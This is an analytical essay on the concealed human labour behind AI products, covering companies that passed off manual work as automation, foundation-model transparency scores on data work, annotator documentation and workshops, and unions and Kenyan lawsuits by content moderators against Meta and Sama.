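When a company changes its name, for whatever reason, workers have more trouble checking its record. CrowdFlower, the platform in Gray and Suri's account of the Uber check, renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018, and Appen bought it the following year. The Uber check, Project Maven and Appen's military contracts are therefore all part of the history of what is now one company, but a worker who searches for one of the names might miss the others. Maxar's intelligence business, which owned GeoHIVE, is now called Vantor. Companies have ordinary reasons for new names, such as mergers, and nobody has shown that these companies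 changed theirs to escape attention.

### Human work sold as AI

In some AI products, people did the work while the customer waited, and companies advertised it as the work of software. A Kenyan labeller quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre considers AI to be human intelligence, with the word "artificial" added to sell it. That goes too far as a description of AI in general, because a trained model can answer new questions without a person's help.

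The shopping app Nate promised to complete purchases on any website with a single tap. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases, when it completed effectively none of them. They alleged that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. When The Information first reported on the manual work in 2022, Nate called doubts about its technology baseless.

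Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. Bloomberg had earlier used Presto's filings to put the share at more than 70 per cent, and reported that some of the helpers worked in the Philippines. Presto first advertised that the system took more than 95 per cent of orders without human intervention, and later that it did so without intervention by restaurant staff. The later claim could be true even if workers in the Philippines corrected most of the orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the commission didn't fine it.

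Both cases were about what the companies told investors. Securities law can punish a company for exaggerating its automation, but that doesn't help the workers who type in the orders.

Accounts differ on how often people reviewed sales at Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where cameras and sensors replace the till. The Information reported in 2024 that the system relied on about 1,000 people in India, and that in 2022 people had reviewed roughly 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the staff mainly labelled video to improve the software, checking only a small minority of shopping visits, when the software could not reliably identify what somebody had taken. The two accounts may partly describe different work, since a person can label the video of a sale for training after the software has worked out the bill. Amazon published no figures to settle the matter. Either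 way, a shopper would have had little reason to expect that a person might watch the recording.

Driverless taxis also get help from people. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, confirmed in 2023 that its cars requested remote assistance every four or five miles on average, and its chief executive said they received it for 2 to 4 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible, although the first suggests much more help than the second. At 12 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles, and 3 per cent of that is about 40 seconds. Cruise's percentage is hard to compare with Presto's 70 per cent, which is a share of orders, because an order might need only a moment's correction.

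Waymo, another driverless taxi company, published an explanation in 2024 of how workers advise its cars in confusing situations. The worker answers a question from the car or suggests a route, and the software continues to drive. But many Americans first learned that some of these workers were in the Philippines in February 2026, when Waymo's safety chief told a Senate committee.

These cases differ mainly in what the companies said. If the charges against Saniger are true, he gave investors a figure he knew was false, which is fraud. Amazon's reviewers are closer to undisclosed assistance, because shoppers could easily assume that software did everything, even if nobody told them it did. Waymo's advisers are a disclosed backup. Presto falls between fraud and undisclosed assistance, since the commission found its statements misleading but brought no criminal charges. A high share of human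 work doesn't by itself make a product fraudulent, because a start-up that openly had people take every order while it trained its software would deceive nobody.

Such products also rely on workers in poorer countries, though how much of the work people do is seldom known. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe workers in Madagascar who watched security footage day and night for cameras sold as intelligent. They also cite a London investment firm that found no evidence of AI in 40 per cent of 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe, and take this as a sign of how much human labour companies conceal. This is weak evidence, because a company without AI may be using conventional software.

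### When secrecy is justified

Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. Task instructions can reveal an unreleased product to competitors. Workers who read other people's chats should keep the contents private. Moderators may need anonymity for their safety. In 2016 a software fault at Facebook exposed moderators' profiles to suspected terrorists whose accounts they had been reviewing, and The Guardian reported the following year that one of the moderators had fled Ireland in fear.

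But each of these reasons justifies withholding only certain facts. Protecting users requires keeping their messages private, but not hiding the wages of the workers who read them. A company can protect moderators by withholding their names and still say how many it employs. Trade secrecy is the easiest reason to abuse. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to Nate's automation figures, even among his own staff, and falsely cited trade secrecy. None of these reasons entitles a company to tell customers that software did something a person did.

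Platforms can also tell workers something about a project without naming the client. Kauffman accepts that some military work has to be secret, and proposes that platforms let workers opt out of projects involving weapons or surveillance. Platforms already ask applicants which devices they own and what music they like, and assign tasks accordingly. The proposal would depend on clients classifying their projects honestly. It would also do less for workers who can't afford to turn down tasks, although they would at least know what they were agreeing to.

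### The objection to the word "invisible"

Pidoux and colleagues object to describing data workers themselves as "invisible", or as an "underclass" doing "dirty work". The members of the African Content Moderators Union, five of whom are co-authors, don't reject the work but want employers to treat it as a skilled occupation, with pay and protection to match. The researchers fear that these words can weaken that claim, even when the writer is sympathetic. Calling workers invisible emphasizes how others have treated them and leaves out their skills.

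The argument draws on the social philosopher Axel Honneth, who argues that the esteem people receive for their work affects how they value themselves. Pidoux and colleagues list skills that they think employers overlook, including adapting to unpredictable demands and coping with distressing material. They compare these with skills that employers have long treated as natural in women and therefore not worth paying for. The comparison is a good one, but if resilience counts as a skill, employers could recruit people who seem resilient instead of paying for counselling.

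The researchers offer no evidence that the word has damaged workers' claims, and they use it themselves, under the heading "Making the Invisible Visible". Kauffman, who did the work for years, also uses it to demand recognition. The objection is strongest when "invisible" describes a person, and much weaker when it describes a relation between some work and a particular observer, as it does for Star and Strauss. Saying that Presto's customers couldn't see who was taking their orders doesn't imply anything about the order-takers' skill.

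Workers who speak publicly also face risks. Pidoux and colleagues report that outsourcing companies have blacklisted several of the union's spokespeople, and that at least three have no stable job.

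## How much of the work goes unreported

Most of what the public knows about data workers' pay comes from leaked documents, union questionnaires and researchers' interviews, although AI companies could publish this information themselves. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have checked how much these companies disclose about their models, including the human work behind the data.

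### What AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that developers can adapt to many uses. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had seven indicators on data labour. They covered the use of human labour, the workers' employer, location, wages and legal protections, and the outside firms the developer had worked with.

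*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has only three indicators on data work. They check whether a company discloses its five largest sources of new data made by people, the instructions those people received, and their pay, location and labour protections. Pay, location and protections now share a single point, so a company that published its workers' wages but not their locations would probably not earn it.

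Wan and colleagues give each company's total score for the 12 indicators on acquiring data, three of which concern labour. A company cannot have earned more points for labour than this total.

| Company | Points for acquiring data (out of 12) | Possible labour points (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 2 |
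| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

AI21 Labs probably earned all three labour points, because the only point it missed seems to be for naming its licensed data, which only IBM did. Meta missed the labour point for instructions. Anthropic earned three points, but one was for listing its methods of acquiring data, so it earned at most two for labour. At least nine of the 13 companies therefore didn't disclose enough to earn all three labour points, and three of those nine disclosed nothing that earned a point.

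IBM's full marks show that a company can meet these standards and still sell its models. IBM's model was fairly small, costing about $10 million by the company's own estimate, and a developer with a much larger budget may have many more suppliers to track. But the indicators cover only the five largest sources, so having more suppliers is a limited excuse.

### How the scores changed

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. These averages are a poor guide to changes in disclosure about labour, because the researchers scored different companies each year and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. A company could now disclose nothing about data workers and still score 97.

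Some of the improvement in 2024 came from companies that said they used no human labour to create training data. If true, this is useful to know, but the public learns nothing from it about the workers at other companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) still listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers were opaque.

Meta's scores allow a more direct comparison. In 2024 the company earned a point for disclosing its instructions for creating data. It lost that point in 2025, when the researchers scored a newer model, Llama 4, for which Meta published no technical report.

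The share of companies contacted by the researchers that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers didn't score them. Microsoft's absence matters here because it runs its own data work platform, UHRS.

### What a point or a zero means

Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond, and scores rose by almost ten points on average as companies corrected or added information.

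A company can earn a point without revealing the fact in question. The researchers generally award the point if the company makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. They also award it if the company says that it doesn't have the information and names the firm that does. This rule is fair to a developer that can't force a supplier to disclose information. But a developer might earn the point for labour practices by naming an outsourcing company, even though the wages stay secret.

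The public may know more than the index's scores suggest, because the researchers count only what a company itself has disclosed. Perrigo's article reports what Sama's labellers took home from their work for OpenAI, for example, but OpenAI earns no points for information that a journalist uncovered.

A company can also score zero on an indicator because it didn't prepare a report. Seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. On 59 per cent of the indicators about how companies build their models, only companies that had prepared their own reports scored a point. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were among the six that hadn't, so their low scores partly reflect a decision not to take part. The researchers also found some evidence that companies that decline to write a report are more secretive in general.

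Several companies explain why they withhold information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic told the researchers that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google argued more specifically that details of its training data could help an attacker poison the data, which means planting examples that make a model misbehave. This is a plausible reason for not naming a supplier, since an attacker could try to get hired there, but a much weaker reason for keeping the hourly wage secret.

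A company's failure to disclose is also weak evidence that its suppliers' conditions are bad. Suppose half of all AI companies use suppliers with bad conditions, and 80 per cent of these companies disclose nothing, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Failure to disclose would then raise the chance that a company's suppliers have bad conditions from 50 to only 57 per cent. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever most companies withhold information for other reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest two such reasons, copyright lawsuits and competition.

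Disclosure might increase if customers asked for it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks, while ordinary users can do little with such information. But Amazon also sells its model to businesses, and it scored only 39. Customers who worry about pirated books or biased answers also may not care what the annotators earned.

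### Two statements about Claude

Anthropic's documents show how much a company can say about data work without answering the index's questions. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, a long document about how it trained and tested the model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude 4, which lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. This helped Anthropic earn the point for disclosing its methods. It confirms that people did the work, but doesn't reveal how many or which firms hired them.

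Anthropic went further in the card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic says it uses data work platforms to find workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. It says it works only with platforms "aligned with our belief in providing fair and ethical compensation", and that its contracts with them include standards for workers' wellbeing.

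This is more than many companies offer, and the mention of contracts matters because a worker's representative could ask to see the standards. But the passage contains no wage, country or platform name, so on its own it wouldn't meet the index's definition of disclosing labour practices. Readers also can't test it, because a platform that pays $3 an hour and one that pays $30 could both claim to believe in fair compensation. Anthropic must have the text of its own standards and could publish it without revealing anything about a supplier's prices.

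### What research papers leave out

University researchers who order labels have fewer commercial secrets to protect than companies do, but they also often say little about the work. Harvey and colleagues cite Klie, Castilho and Gurevych (2024), who point out that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all. Guidance is available, since other researchers have proposed many ways to document a dataset.

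Harvey and colleagues reviewed publications on annotation quality. Some recommended good practices and others surveyed common ones, but the team struggled to find any that described the decisions annotation teams had made. They interviewed researchers partly to fill this gap. Without such a description, someone who downloads a dataset can't know whether annotators could answer "can't tell", or whether a manager threw out the answers of everyone who disagreed.

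Known mistakes also go unreported. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which users of public datasets regularly found wrong labels but generally didn't document or publish their findings. The next person to use the data may have to find the same errors again.

Researchers usually give such details when they study people. Harvey and colleagues report that their interviews lasted an hour, that all participants gave consent and received a $50 gift card, and that an ethics board reviewed the project. They also list the participants' roles, race and gender. A paper that used 40 paid workers to label posts could include the same facts in a short paragraph. Some papers do report pay, such as the one in which Prolific workers checked a language model's ratings of legal evidence.

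Reported hourly rates, however, can overstate what workers earn. Many platforms pay by the task, so a client has to work out the hourly rate from the time it expects the task to take. If it pays $1 for a task it expects to take four minutes, it can report a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who needs six minutes earns $10 an hour, and less if she spent time looking for the task.

A paper that leaves out workers' pay isn't evidence that the pay was bad, since its authors may have lacked space or not thought to include it. Even if every paper gave full details, they would cover only work that led to a publication. Automatik, for example, had no reason to write a paper about its photographs of canteen trays.

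### What official records would show

Companies that offer foundation models in the European Union must now publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues report that the rules took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. They designed their indicators to match the template's categories and expect the summaries to raise companies' scores in later editions.

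But the legal duty concerns the content used for training, and a company can describe that content without saying what the people who wrote or labelled it earned. Scores on training data could therefore improve considerably while scores on labour stay the same. On public disclosure, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies only encourages them to consider publishing more of their documentation.

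Labour statistics could miss many data workers too. In Raymond and colleagues' survey of Egyptian platform workers, nearly half had another job, and almost two thirds of those jobs were full-time. A labour survey that recorded only each person's main job would classify roughly three in ten of these workers under another occupation. Financial records might not help much either, because 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to bring their earnings into Egypt.

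Employees of outsourcing companies should be easier to count because their employers have offices and payrolls, but misleading job titles can lead to them being counted in the wrong industry.

### Why the headcounts differ so much

Estimates of the workforce range from millions to hundreds of millions, mostly because they count different groups. Smart and colleagues refer to "millions of data annotation workers", but add that reliable estimates are hard to find because the statistics are often proprietary. Six of the paper's seven authors were affiliated with Google, so even researchers at one of the largest AI companies either had no better figure or weren't free to publish it.

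The largest numbers come from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, which estimated in 2023 that the world had 154 million to 435 million online gig workers of all kinds. Casilli's figure of 150 million is just below that range. Raymond and colleagues define data work and then cite the World Bank on "this type" of work, so a reader could mistake the whole range for a count of data workers.

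The World Bank's range covers all online gig workers, including freelance designers who have never labelled anything, but it leaves out data workers who aren't gig workers, such as salaried annotators at outsourcing companies. If one in a hundred online gig workers did data work, that would be between 1.5 and 4.4 million people. If one in ten did, it would be between 15 and 44 million. Estimates of "millions" of data workers and "hundreds of millions" of online gig workers can therefore both be right.

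Adding up the platforms' own figures would cause other errors. Workers reach Microsoft's UHRS through other companies, such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma. Someone who had registered with all three and worked on UHRS could appear four times in a total of registered users. Raymond and colleagues found 11 major platforms in use in Egypt, and workers moved easily between them. Many accounts also belong to people who signed up and never came back. Shared accounts lower the total, since two relatives who take turns on one account count as one worker.

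A rough correction for all three problems is

people = A·a·s / m

where A is the total number of accounts, a the share in use, s the average number of people using each active account and m the average number of accounts each person uses. Suppose that ten platforms have a million accounts each, that 20 per cent of the accounts are active, that one active account in ten has two users and that each person uses 2.5 accounts. The ten million accounts then represent 880,000 people. If these people worked as little as the Egyptians did, about 12.3 hours a week, they would do the work of some 270,000 people with 40-hour jobs.

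These numbers are invented, but they could all describe the same workforce. A company might advertise ten million workers to impress clients, but 270,000 would be a better figure for estimating how much labour AI needs.

The count also depends on the period it covers. Raymond and colleagues measured how much people's platform earnings varied over three months. In the largest group, the variation was greater than the average, which over three months usually means that most of the money came in one month. A count of people who worked in the past month would miss some of this group whom a three-month count would include.

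Over a year, turnover makes a large difference. If the workforce stays the same size and people remain for an average of T months, the number who do some data work during the year is

N·(1 + 12/T)

where N is the number working at any one time. With an average stay of six months, three times as many people pass through in a year as are working on a given day. Most of the Egyptian respondents had been on their platforms for less than seven months. That isn't the same as a completed stay, because they were still working there, but it suggests that turnover may be high.

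The Egyptian survey itself can't provide a total, because it describes the people who answered but not how many others there were. Two surveys on the same platform would make an estimate possible. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking the first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the second. If 1,000 workers answered a survey in March, another 1,000 answered one in April, and 50 people answered both, the estimated workforce would be

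1,000 × 1,000 / 50 = 20,000

This method assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer. But people who are online all day are probably more likely to answer both surveys than people who log in once a week. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. So the method is more useful for checking a platform's claims than for producing an exact count.

Hours worked would be a better measure than headcount of how many people depend on data work and how much of it AI requires. Even a perfect headcount would give a student who labels ten pictures on a Sunday the same weight as someone who labels pictures for 50 hours a week. At least some platforms already record the time workers spend on each task.

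## Attempts to give workers a say

A reliable count of data workers would help researchers and governments, but it wouldn't give the workers any influence. Several groups have tried to give them a say at different stages of the process. Some want better records of how datasets are made, others want annotators to help choose the categories, and a group of former moderators in Nairobi wants a court to treat the client as their employer.

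### A record of who decided what

The outsourcing companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia kept no record of who had made each labelling decision. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared six existing schemes for describing datasets to find out what such a record should contain. Five covered what a dataset contained. Only one covered the hierarchy among the people who produced it, only one how they settled disagreements, and only one the reasons for the label categories.

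The researchers offered companies business reasons to write these things down. A record preserves know-how when workers leave, helps settle arguments with clients, and makes it easier to trace the cause of a public failure. The researchers were less sure about making records compulsory, since companies might treat them as one more form to fill in.

*Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when both companies tried it. In 2019 Alamo, the company in Buenos Aires, mainly documented its workers' errors and showed everyone's performance on a scoreboard the whole company could see. The researchers criticised this, and Alamo put Nati, the former quality analyst from the petrol station project, in charge of a new system. Her team created a "Wiki" for each project, describing its tools, procedures and lessons. Some clients read the Wikis,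 corrected them and used them in their own offices.

Team leaders had to do most of the writing. One of them, Sole, said they were now thinking mainly about what clients wanted to see. Many annotators couldn't open the full documents, and some didn't know they were allowed to look at other projects' Wikis. When annotators asked for complete versions, managers said that the information was sensitive and that clients often wanted it restricted.

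The company in Sofia designed forms for its dealings with clients. Eva, the founder, wanted a written record of each client's order so that the client couldn't add requirements later. By November 2021, workers in Syria were doing 90 per cent of the company's projects through a partner organisation there. The forms were in English, which most of these workers couldn't read, and had no section on what workers needed to know.

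In one workshop, three researchers from a Nordic university, clients of the Sofia company, played the part of annotators. They were building a system to raise the alarm when somebody fell into a harbour. They listed the questions they thought annotators would ask, such as which labels to use and how precise the outlines had to be. The Syrian annotators then added questions the clients had missed, about how much they would earn, whether the data could harm the people in it, and whether it might disturb the people who had to look at it.

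Pay mattered to the annotators partly because managers split the client's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done. The annotators also had no say in the team's size. A sixth person on a team of five would cut everybody's share by a sixth, even if the newcomer did very little. The annotators asked for documents stating the project's pay, purpose and difficulty, and for written promises from clients not to use personal data for harmful purposes. Alamo's annotators, who had fixed salaries, cared more about clients' quality standards, which affected their performance reviews.

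The trial shows that workers can say quite precisely what a useful record would contain, but it gave them much less control over who could read one. Alamo repeatedly declined to invite a client to the workshops and turned down a session without managers, citing scheduling problems, so its annotators may have held back some complaints. The Syrian annotators did have their own session, where they talked mostly about earning a living wage. The researchers then helped them start a discussion with the company's managers. The annotators could have learned their share of the payment in advance from a document, but they would still have needed somebody to negotiate with.

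### Annotators who can change the categories

In most data work, the client sets the categories before the annotators start. Gao and colleagues, who ran the workshops on news reports about the killing of women, instead brought a draft list of categories and expected participants to change it.

In December 2024, 50 activists, journalists and researchers met online. In groups of five to ten, they each labelled up to three articles and then compared their answers. Participants pointed out that pictures can also distort a story, so the organisers added images to the task. Participants also proposed a label for passive phrasing that excuses the killer. In 2025 the organisers held a Spanish workshop with 31 participants and an English one with 14. They made the groups smaller, let some participants lead them, and invited people to bring articles from their own regions.

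Afterwards, 28 people kept labelling at home, with a group chat and a weekly video call where they could question the categories. They labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total, counting an article once for each person who labelled it. A collection the size of ImageNet would be too large to discuss this way, but a commercial client could hold a similar workshop with ten annotators before fixing the instructions for everyone else. Such a workshop might have revealed earlier that the street-labelling categories did not cover people lying on the ground.

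The first workshop was unpaid. For the later ones, participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour session, or $100 if they led a group. People who labelled at home got $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five articles. Someone who labelled 60 articles earned at most $190, or about $3.17 per article, while someone who labelled one earned $40. The organisers set these rates without consulting the participants, because they thought their budget and their universities' payment rules left little to discuss. Some payments also arrived late.

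Even in these workshops, annotators could influence the categories but not the pay. Unlike most data workers, the participants already cared about the subject, shared feminist commitments and could leave without losing their livelihood. The workshops are good evidence that annotators improve categories when asked, but they don't show whether people who depend on a client would speak as freely.

### Workers as researchers

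Milagros Miceli explains in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that she started the Inquiry so that data workers could investigate their own workplaces. Her years of interviewing them had helped her career but had not improved their conditions. The Inquiry is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. According to the Inquiry's *Our Methodology*, each worker spends two to four months on a project, chooses the questions and methods, and is paid for every hour. Trained researchers teach the workers how to collect and analyse data, and local lawyers check the results before publication.

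By 2026, the Data Workers' Inquiry website listed 19 participating workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. Some studied details that outsiders could easily miss. Alexis Chávez examined how MTurk paid some Latin American workers in Amazon gift cards, which made them more dependent in countries with unstable currencies. Mophat Okinyi studied what happened to Kenyans after Remotasks, another platform, closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024.

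Some of the projects led to practical help. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator, found dismissed Sama workers, mostly migrant women, stranded in Nairobi without money. The organisers raised funds, and Ranta helped eleven of the women and other workers get home. The organisers also supported workers at Telus in Germany who founded a works council, a body that German law entitles to information and consultation. Most of the credit for the council goes to the workers and the law, but the council will keep those rights after the research ends.

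Miceli acknowledges that the project couldn't change the conditions of most data workers. Investigating their own experiences also distressed some participants, and she regrets not bringing in a trauma therapist sooner. Because the organisers looked for people who already belonged to unions, works councils or similar groups, the projects are better at identifying problems than at showing how common they are. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presents the method as one others can copy.

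The African Content Moderators Union had a similar role in mapping African outsourcing companies. Pidoux and colleagues describe seven months of weekly meetings between the union's members and PersonalData.IO, a data rights organisation. The two groups agreed on how to divide the budget and jointly wrote the consent form and data-handling plan. This gave workers who feared reprisals some control over who would see their answers.

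### Reviews, unions and associations

MTurk let clients reject workers' answers but gave workers no way to review clients. Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that displayed workers' reviews of a client next to its tasks. Workers rated how fairly clients judged their work, how well and how quickly they paid, and whether they answered messages. Workers didn't need Amazon's permission to do this, and if the Brexit researchers were right about clients' fear of bad reviews, the ratings had some effect. But Turkopticon could only help workers avoid bad clients, which was little use to those with no other tasks to choose from. It also lost its original purpose when Amazon shut MTurk.

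Unions aim to negotiate. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators whose work served Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, founded what became the African Content Moderators Union, with support from Kenya's Communications Workers' Union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Its members worked for different outsourcing companies, so the union could survive if a client changed suppliers. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that they wanted the technology companies themselves to acknowledge the harm the work does to people. It makes sense to focus on the clients, because an outsourcing company can raise wages only as far as the client's price allows. But it also makes the union's task harder, since the clients say that they don't employ its members.

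Kenya's Data Labelers Association organises annotators, including those supervised only by software. According to Koebler, it demands better pay and benefits, mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. Ending the confidentiality agreements may be the most useful demand to pursue first, because workers who can't compare their pay will struggle to bargain over it.

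A Kenyan court ruling has made organising somewhat easier. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The ruling probably helps cleaners or packers in a unionised factory more than annotators, whose client is often on another continent and has no local agreement that could cover them.

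### Can the client be the employer?

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in May 2022 over his working conditions. In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and said it would close its moderation centre in Nairobi. Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg company. A group of the dismissed moderators sued all three companies that March. The number of plaintiffs was 43 in early reports and 183 or 185 in later ones.

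The moderators say they lost their jobs for trying to organise a union, and that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Meta and Sama described the dismissals as redundancies. Before a court can rule on that dispute, it has to decide whether Meta can be a party to the case. Meta argued that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that isn't based in Kenya, and that it never employed the moderators.

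Kenya's labour court rejected the argument about location in Motaung's case in February 2023 and in the dismissals case in April 2023. At an early stage of the second case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer". According to Conflict of Laws, one reason was that they reviewed posts using Facebook's own software. Meta and the moderators tried mediation, but Eastleigh Voice reports that the talks collapsed in October 2023.

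The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024, establishing that Kenyan courts could hear the moderators' claims. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* notes that the judges left the dispute over the dismissals for the labour court to decide. The ruling didn't establish that Meta had treated anyone unlawfully, and the early remark about the "true employer" isn't a final judgment either.

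The cases stalled again in February 2026, when the labour court postponed a ruling in both. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reports that neither had reached trial, almost four years after Motaung sued. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Kenyan group called The Oversight Lab was still demanding compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for outsourcing. The group argued that workers have to pursue a contractor while they cannot hold the company that benefits from their work accountable.

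It is hard to predict how much the moderators suing Meta in Kenya will receive, because a court could award far less than they claim, or nothing. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that some 185 moderators are asking for $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. In the United States, Meta settled a case over moderators' mental health in 2020 for $52 million. Global Voices' *Lawsuit against Meta in Kenya paves the way for African countries* (2023) reports that the settlement covered more than 11,000 moderators, so the average was below $5,000. Thirty other former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

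A final ruling that Meta was the employer could affect workers well beyond these moderators, depending on the court's reasons. If the test is control over the work, the French start-up that tested individual annotators in Madagascar over video would look more like an employer than a client that only emails a list of labels. Clients might then stop training annotators directly and leave every question to the outsourcing company, which would reduce their legal risk but also remove one of the few ways workers can reach them. A rule making clients responsible for basic working conditions, regardless of how closely they supervise, would avoid this problem.

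Kenya's government has an interest in the outcome because it hopes that outsourcing will create jobs. When Sama faced the lawsuits, it took its problem to the president, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article about a separate case against Meta, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government has in effect taken the company's side.

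### Laws that stop at the platform or the border

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, introduced in Kenya in 2024, proposed to make outsourcing companies, rather than their clients, liable for claims by outsourced staff. Under such a rule, moderators could still sue Sama, but they would lose their claim against the client, which has the most money and the most control over the task.

European law has moved towards protecting workers, but mainly those on platforms. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Under the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, that person is legally presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons, which addresses several of workers' complaints about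 sudden bans. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact each other privately.

The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It could therefore help the language worker in Portugal who did tasks for Outlier, but not a Venezuelan who did the same tasks from Caracas. It also doesn't cover annotators in Antananarivo who label trays for a Paris start-up, because they work outside the EU. They already have an employer, so a presumption that they are employees wouldn't address their problems even if it applied.

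The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, could reach further. In 2025 its members decided to prepare a binding convention on platform work and an accompanying recommendation, and put the final text on the agenda for June 2026. But an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and they still have to enforce it. Because this one concerns platforms, it would also do little for salaried staff at a company such as Sama. They would gain more from rules on short contracts, supply chains or the client's liability.

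### Voluntary standards and pressure from clients

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, tries to influence companies without waiting for a law. It scores them on pay, conditions, contracts, management and whether workers have a collective voice, then publishes the results. A company can raise its score by improving its terms. The scores may help workers choose a platform, but workers with few choices need somebody else to act on the results.

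Research that Pidoux and colleagues cite suggests that clients are in the best position to bring about change, although the companies that let researchers in may also be the most willing to change. A client could make a minimum Fairwork score a condition of its contracts. Anthropic says its contracts already cover workers' wellbeing, so adding a published, independent test would be a fairly small step for it.

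Standards for outsourcing companies work only if clients make concessions too. If a client demands better counselling and longer breaks but pays the same price per label, the outsourcing company has to find the money elsewhere and may raise workers' targets. Standards that cover only the outsourcing company's duties can therefore leave workers with new formal rights but less time for each task, so the assessment should also cover the client's price and deadlines.

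### Would the work move away?

The usual objection to all of this is that clients will take their work to a cheaper country or give it to machines. Work has moved. The company in Sofia gave its projects to refugees living in Bulgaria, but in 2021 it switched to partner organisations in Syria and Iraq. Remotasks shut out thousands of African workers at once. In April 2026, after trying and failing to keep a contract with Meta, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

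These cases show how quickly a client or platform can remove large numbers of jobs, so workers have good reason to take the threat seriously. They are much weaker evidence that higher labour costs cause the moves, because none followed a known pay rise and a contract can be lost for many reasons. When Meta replaced Sama with Majorel in 2023, the work stayed in Nairobi. If the moderators are right that the companies wanted to punish them for organising, the companies were reacting to their bargaining power rather than their wages.

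Under Sama's contracts with OpenAI, doubling the junior labellers' take-home pay would have added about 12 per cent to the price if OpenAI had covered the raise, or somewhat more with the extra tax. A client might accept that to keep a trained team, particularly for work in languages that few people elsewhere speak. It would have less reason to do so for simple pictures, which annotators in many countries can label. If software can do the labelling well enough, clients may be unwilling to pay even the old wage.

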